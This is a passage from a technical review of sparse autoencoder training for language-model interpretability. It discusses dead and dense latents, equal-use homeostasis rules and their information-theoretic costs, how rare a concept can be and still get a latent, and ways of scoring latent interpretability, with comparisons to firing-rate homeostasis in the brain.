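The adaptive elastic net left fewer dead latents in every row but the first, but reconstructed the activations less well in all six. On Llama with about 128 active latents, it had roughly 80,000 live latents to TopK's 26,000, but explained less variance than TopK did with only 32 active. Chaudhry and colleagues describe this as a different balance between reconstruction and use of the dictionary, but it is a large loss for someone who needs accurate reconstructions.

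Activity was also spread more evenly across latents. On Pythia with 128 active latents, the tenth of latents that fired most often accounted for 48% of firings, compared with 86% under TopK, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.90 to 0.67. Some of the extra live latents may be near-copies of others. On Pythia with 32 active latents, the 90th percentile of similarity between decoder vectors was 0.63, compared with 0.33 for TopK, which would be expected if the L2 term spreads activity among similar latents. On Llama the difference was reversed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

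Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that many of the latents still dead on Llama may represent features too rare to appear in a limited training run. That could be true of some, but they count dead latents over a window of about 41 million tokens, in which an average latent would fire about 40,000 times at this sparsity. Only latents for extremely rare features could fail to fire in that window by chance.

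### Correlation or a large mean?

The main evidence that correlation causes latents to die comes from artificial data. Chaudhry and colleagues built 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, each combining its own random direction with one direction shared by all. Every input was a sum of 16 atoms with coefficients between 1 and 3. When the atoms had no shared direction, few latents died under any method. When the shared direction made up 90% of each atom's squared length, 97.7% of latents died under TopK with 16 active, and 40.9% died under the adaptive elastic net. In that case, the adaptive elastic net also reconstructed slightly better, with an explained variance of 0.51 against 0.47 for TopK.

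This test also gives the inputs a large mean, because all the coefficients are positive and each input contains the common direction 16 times. By a rough calculation, the mean has a length of about 30 and the standard deviations have a combined length of about 3.4. The outlier ratio is therefore about 9, compared with about 0.1 without the common direction. At a ratio of 9, the formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that, before training starts, about 95% of latents already can't enter the top 16. The large mean could account for nearly all the deaths under TopK, without any instability in the code.

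Subtracting the mean before training would help to separate the two explanations, because it wouldn't change how correlated the atoms are. If most latents then survived, the mean was the cause. The Llama experiments don't settle the question either, because they rescaled each activation vector but started the decoder bias at zero instead of at the mean. Correlation may still matter after the mean is subtracted, particularly in dictionaries with many similar atoms, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

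### A penalty that shrinking cannot reduce

An ordinary L1 penalty falls whenever a latent's activations shrink, all the way to zero. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a penalty without this incentive, for autoencoders whose latents respond to products of input values. For each latent, it collects the activations over all $n$ tokens in a batch into a vector $v$ and computes

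$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lVert v \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. With 100 tokens, a latent that is equally active on 25 of them scores 0.44, one that is active on 4 scores 0.11 and one that is active on a single token scores 0. Halving all the activations halves both quantities and leaves the score unchanged, so a latent can lower its penalty only by becoming more selective. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) adds a learned offset for each latent, which the penalty subtracts from its activations first.

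The penalty has no target frequency. It always favours rarer firing, down to one token per batch, so only the reconstruction loss keeps common features firing often. In a ReLU autoencoder, the penalty would remove one cause of dead latents but couldn't revive one that was already dead.

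## Whether units should be used equally

Perrinet's gain, DeSieno's conscience and equal quotas all steer every unit towards the same selection frequency. This makes sense if the units are interchangeable before training. Perrinet assumes this of neurons that compete within one population, which he expects to carry similar information. The assumption is plausible for small image patches, where an edge at one position is probably about as common as the same edge a few pixels away. It is much harder to defend for language, where some words and topics are far more common than others.

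### Equal use as an ideal

Equal use leaves no atom idle. Perrinet's information argument also favours it because each selection then has the most entropy and a receiver can read every atom's activity more accurately on one common scale.

Research on vector quantisation arrived at the same ideal and also worked out its cost. According to *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps*, a map is optimal for information theory when all its neurons fire with the same probability. Villmann and Claussen compare this goal with the more usual one of minimising squared error. Where the data have density $P$, a large codebook should place its vectors with density

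$$\rho \propto P^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for the most information and $d/(d+2)$ for the least squared error. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions that the data really fill. A vector's share of the wins is proportional to $P/\rho$, or $P^{1-\alpha}$.

If one region of the data is a thousand times as dense as another, vectors in both regions should win equally often to maximize information. To minimize squared error, each vector in the dense region should win 100 times as often as one in the other region if the data have one dimension, about 3 times as often with ten dimensions, and only 1.15 times as often with a hundred. Equal use therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the data fill many dimensions. Perrinet's finding that homeostasis hardly changed coding accuracy is consistent with this, although the formula assumes one vector per input and his method combines several atoms.

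In vector quantisation, a dense region gets more vectors, each covering a smaller area, so common data are represented in more detail. Splitting common data among many units becomes a problem when the data consist of separate features and each unit is supposed to represent one of them.

### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose feature A is present in 10% of inputs and feature B in 0.1%, the two never occur together, and the dictionary has two units. With one unit per feature, the selection frequencies are 10% and 0.1%. A rule that makes them equal without changing their total sets both to 5.05%. The unit for B is then selected mostly for inputs that don't contain B. If it takes over the inputs for which the unit for A is no longer selected, those inputs contain A.

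| | One unit per feature | Equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency of unit 1 | 10% | 5.05% |
| Selection frequency of unit 2 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Share of unit 2's firings that indicate B | 100% | 2% |
| Entropy of each selection | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about which feature is present | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |

Equal use raises the entropy about twelvefold, but if the rule divides A's inputs arbitrarily, the selection carries only an eighth as much information about which feature is present. Entropy measures how hard a selection is to predict, so arbitrary selection can raise it too. The entropy argument therefore fails when features differ greatly in frequency and the units can't divide the common ones meaningfully.

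A larger dictionary can avoid the false firings. With 101 units, 100 can share A and one can represent B, so that each fires on 0.1% of inputs. But this uses 100 units for one feature, which is worthwhile only if A has real subtypes, as common concepts sometimes do. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven more specific ones in the one with 34 million.

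The damage also depends on how strictly the rule enforces equality. With a target of 5.05%, Perrinet's formula gives unit 1 a gain of 0.77 and unit 2 a gain of 2.31. Unit 2 can then take an input from unit 1 only if unit 2's match score is at least a third of unit 1's. That never happens if the two features are at right angles, so the frequencies stay unequal and each unit keeps its feature. Földiák's rule is stricter, because it keeps lowering unit 2's threshold until the unit reaches its target, whatever inputs the unit has to respond to.

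### Weaker versions of the rule

One reply is to apply homeostasis only during learning, as Perrinet's method allows. That works if the features are about equally common. In the two-feature example, removing the rule at the end of learning would be too late, because 98% of the inputs that trained unit 2 would have contained A, turning its vector towards A. The rule would have to be removed early enough for ordinary training to return unit 2 to B.

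Giving each group of units its own target firing frequency, as Group Bias Adaptation does, would allow one unit to fire on 10% of inputs and another on 0.1%. The designer needs a reasonable guess at the range of feature frequencies, but does not need to know which feature has which frequency.

A still weaker rule limits only the extremes. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a large set of autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, treated it as satisfactory if about 10% of latents never fired in 100,000 tokens, and aimed to keep the share of latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens below 2%. With one unit per feature, both units in the example would pass, since unit 2 would fire about 100 times in 100,000 inputs. These limits are based on experience rather than theory, and the first also counts some healthy latents that rarely fire.

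Another option is to keep the rule and change the data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that training on broad data makes an autoencoder use its limited number of latents for common, generic patterns. They instead trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 activations from 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these explained up to 20% more variance. Medical concepts that would be rare in general text are common in this dataset, so their latents get frequent updates without having to fire on anything else. The drawback is that the autoencoder suits only one domain.

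### Latents that are almost always active

Equal use would also rule out latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They tested whether dense latents are artifacts of training or reflect something in the language model.

In their main test, they took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set the activations to zero within it. Then they trained a new autoencoder on the remaining activations. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. Removing the dense subspace left far fewer dense latents in the new autoencoder than removing the ordinary one did, whether the autoencoders had 16,384 or 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the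 number of dense latents.

Dense latents therefore come from the activations, not from chance in a particular run. But the test can't show that they are useful to the language model, because a large mean activation also produces latents that fire on every input (see the outlier ratio), and removing the directions it lies along would eliminate those latents too.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors point in almost exactly the opposite direction. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

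The better evidence that dense latents matter comes from looking at what particular ones do. Sun and colleagues describe six classes.

- **Position latents** track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. This is relevant to every token, so a dense signal is a sensible way to represent it.
- **Context-binding latents** follow the current topic, but the topic they stand for changes from text to text.
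- **Nullspace latents** lie mostly in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them help to control how confident the prediction is.
- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. They account for 20% of the dense latents in layer 25.
- **Meaningful-word latents** distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the".
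- **PCA latents** reconstruct the direction in which the activations vary most, and have no obvious meaning.

Experiments provide causal evidence for two of these classes. Removing one pair of nullspace latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, but much less so when the researchers froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step. This suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. To test context-binding latents, the researchers pushed the activations towards one member of a pair, let the model continue the text, and had another language model judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

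These explanations cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real dense signals may not match individual latents, because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. In support of this, the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace stays the same when training starts from different random weights, while the individual latents change.

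The question matters in practice because some researchers have tried to remove dense latents. A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected to changing the sparsity penalty to split dense latents into rarer ones. If a dense latent is one axis of a real dense subspace, splitting it could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. As in the two-feature example, the common feature would be divided among units to get a better distribution.

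### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

The evidence suggests that a concept can be too rare to have a latent, and that the cutoff depends on how many latents are alive. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each autoencoder had a latent for them. They estimated a concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while elements rarely or never mentioned in the text did not.

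Templeton and colleagues found that in all three of their autoencoders, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves relating this chance to frequency nearly coincided. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live latents, and a concept had a 50% chance at roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. If all 34 million latents had been live and the same relation held, concepts nearly three times rarer could have had the same chance.

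This is a strong argument for keeping latents alive, but it also shows why they should not be used equally. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so an average live latent fired at most once in 40,000 tokens. A concept at the limit of what the dictionary can represent appears about 300 times less often than that. If its latent had to fire at the average rate, nearly all of its firings would be on something else. In any dictionary with this limit, the rarest concepts it can represent appear about $k$ times less often than an average live latent fires, where $k$ is the number of active latents per token.

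The frequencies are approximate because searching for a name such as "lead", the metal, also finds its other meanings, and a latent can respond to a concept that the text doesn't name. The autoencoders and Claude 3 Sonnet also learned from similar mixtures of text, so the results don't show whether a concept lacks a latent because the autoencoder missed it or because the language model had learned it poorly. But the language model had learned some rare concepts well. It could list all the London boroughs, although only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest autoencoder.

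A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Even a dictionary with no dead latents might therefore represent many rare concepts only as combinations of latents.

### Whether a live latent is a useful one

Rare firing is not a reliable sign of a poor latent. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measured firing frequencies on 500,000 activations and found no correlation with interpretability. One of the most interpretable latents, which detects a raised diaphragm on one side of the chest, fired on only 159 of the 500,000 activations and had a detection score of 0.97 out of 1. The mostly uninterpretable latents in Bricken and colleagues' ultralow-density cluster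 fired far less often than this one.

*Jumping Ahead* found that high-frequency latents tend to be less interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, reports a high-frequency band in which almost no latent had a clear interpretation. The way interpretability is tested may partly explain these results. A judge sees examples that activate a latent and is asked what they have in common, so a latent that tracks position in a text would look meaningless even though it has a definite function.

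Scores for rare latents can also be too high. Zhang and Wang point out that if a test uses randomly chosen inputs, a rare latent may not fire on any of them. Predicting that the latent never fires then gets a perfect score, whatever the explanation. In their own test, a language model is given an explanation of a latent and three inputs that activate it weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to rank the inputs by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

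Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 600 autoencoders and grouped the latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation. The model ranked all three inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small on average but larger for BatchTopK, where accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. The gap was not significant for JumpReLU or for gated autoencoders, which learn separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The overall gap remained when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

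At least in BatchTopK autoencoders, then, the latents that contribute least are not the worst ones. This weakens the case for making them fire more. It might seem to strengthen the case for using dominant latents less, although those latents were also the most redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. Dominant latents had 1.64 times as many such partners as the average active latent (median across autoencoders).

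Zhang and Wang call some of these pairs feature sharding, in which latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample but 7 times together, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, both raised the score of the same test token by a similar amount. Counting firings makes the two latents look like separate features, even though they have similar effects on the model.

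Sharding can lower the number of dead latents without adding new directions to the dictionary. A cap on firing frequency would probably encourage it, because several latents can share a frequently used direction without any of them exceeding the cap. Zhang and Wang didn't test such a cap, but they did check how common sharding is, and found that 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder vectors fired at largely separate positions.

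Another way to judge a latent is to see whether it reappears when training starts from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) did this with dictionaries of 32,768 latents and tested each latent's explanation on 100 sequences that activated it and 100 that didn't. Latents that reappeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. Judging latents only by whether they reappear would therefore exclude some meaningful ones.

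None of these studies separates revived latents from those that never died. The indirect evidence is not very encouraging. The extra latents that AuxK kept alive in Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't improve reconstruction, and some of the extra latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests matched no true feature. Recording when each latent died and revived during training, then scoring the two groups separately, would compare them directly with little extra work.

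### Firing rates in the brain

Homeostasis in the brain gives some support to equal use, but more for groups of neurons than for single neurons. In *Efficient coding explains neural response homeostasis and stimulus-specific adaptation*, Young and Ahmadian (2025) asked how neurons should set their gains to carry as much information as possible for the energy they use on spikes. They held fixed which stimuli each neuron responds to and varied only how strongly it responds.

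In the simplest case, the noise is independent, its variance equals the mean spike count, and the signal is much stronger than the noise. The part of their objective that depends on the mean rate $r_a$ of unit $a$ then reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r_a - \mu\, r_a$$

where $\mu$ is the cost of a spike. The first term grows more and more slowly as the rate rises, while the second grows steadily, so the best rate is $1/(2\mu)$. This is the same for every unit and doesn't depend on how common its preferred stimulus is. If that stimulus becomes more common, the gain should fall until the mean rate returns to its old value. In simulations with several kinds of noise, the best rates changed by less than 3% on average when the environment changed.

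Equal mean activity would not cause false firings in the two-feature example, because a unit for B can reach the same mean rate as a unit for A by responding a hundred times as strongly whenever B appears. This goal is therefore different from equal selection frequency, and closer to SparseNet's variance rule. But real neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast, so units for very rare features would still not reach the same mean rate.

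In brain recordings, individual neurons fire at unequal rates. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, review evidence that a few neurons are highly active and many fire at low rates. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* found a lognormal distribution of firing rates in rats, meaning that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate* found a roughly lognormal distribution in the primary visual cortex, both with a blank screen and in response to images.

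Young and Ahmadian reconcile the two by treating each unit in their theory as a cluster of neurons with similar preferences. Each cluster's total firing rate should be stable and about the same as the others', but to a first approximation it makes no difference how that total is divided among the cluster's neurons. When the neurons' preferences differ slightly, the best division has an approximately lognormal distribution of rates spanning several orders of magnitude. Many neurons should be silent, and which ones are silent can change with the environment. On this account, a unit that is dead on one dataset may still be useful on another.

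The wide spread of measured rates doesn't rule out a common target for individual neurons. SAILnet's units shared one target and still ended up with roughly lognormal rates. But homeostasis doesn't require a common target, since each neuron could return to its own set point. Measuring the distribution of rates at one moment can't distinguish these possibilities, but following the same neurons through a change in the environment could.
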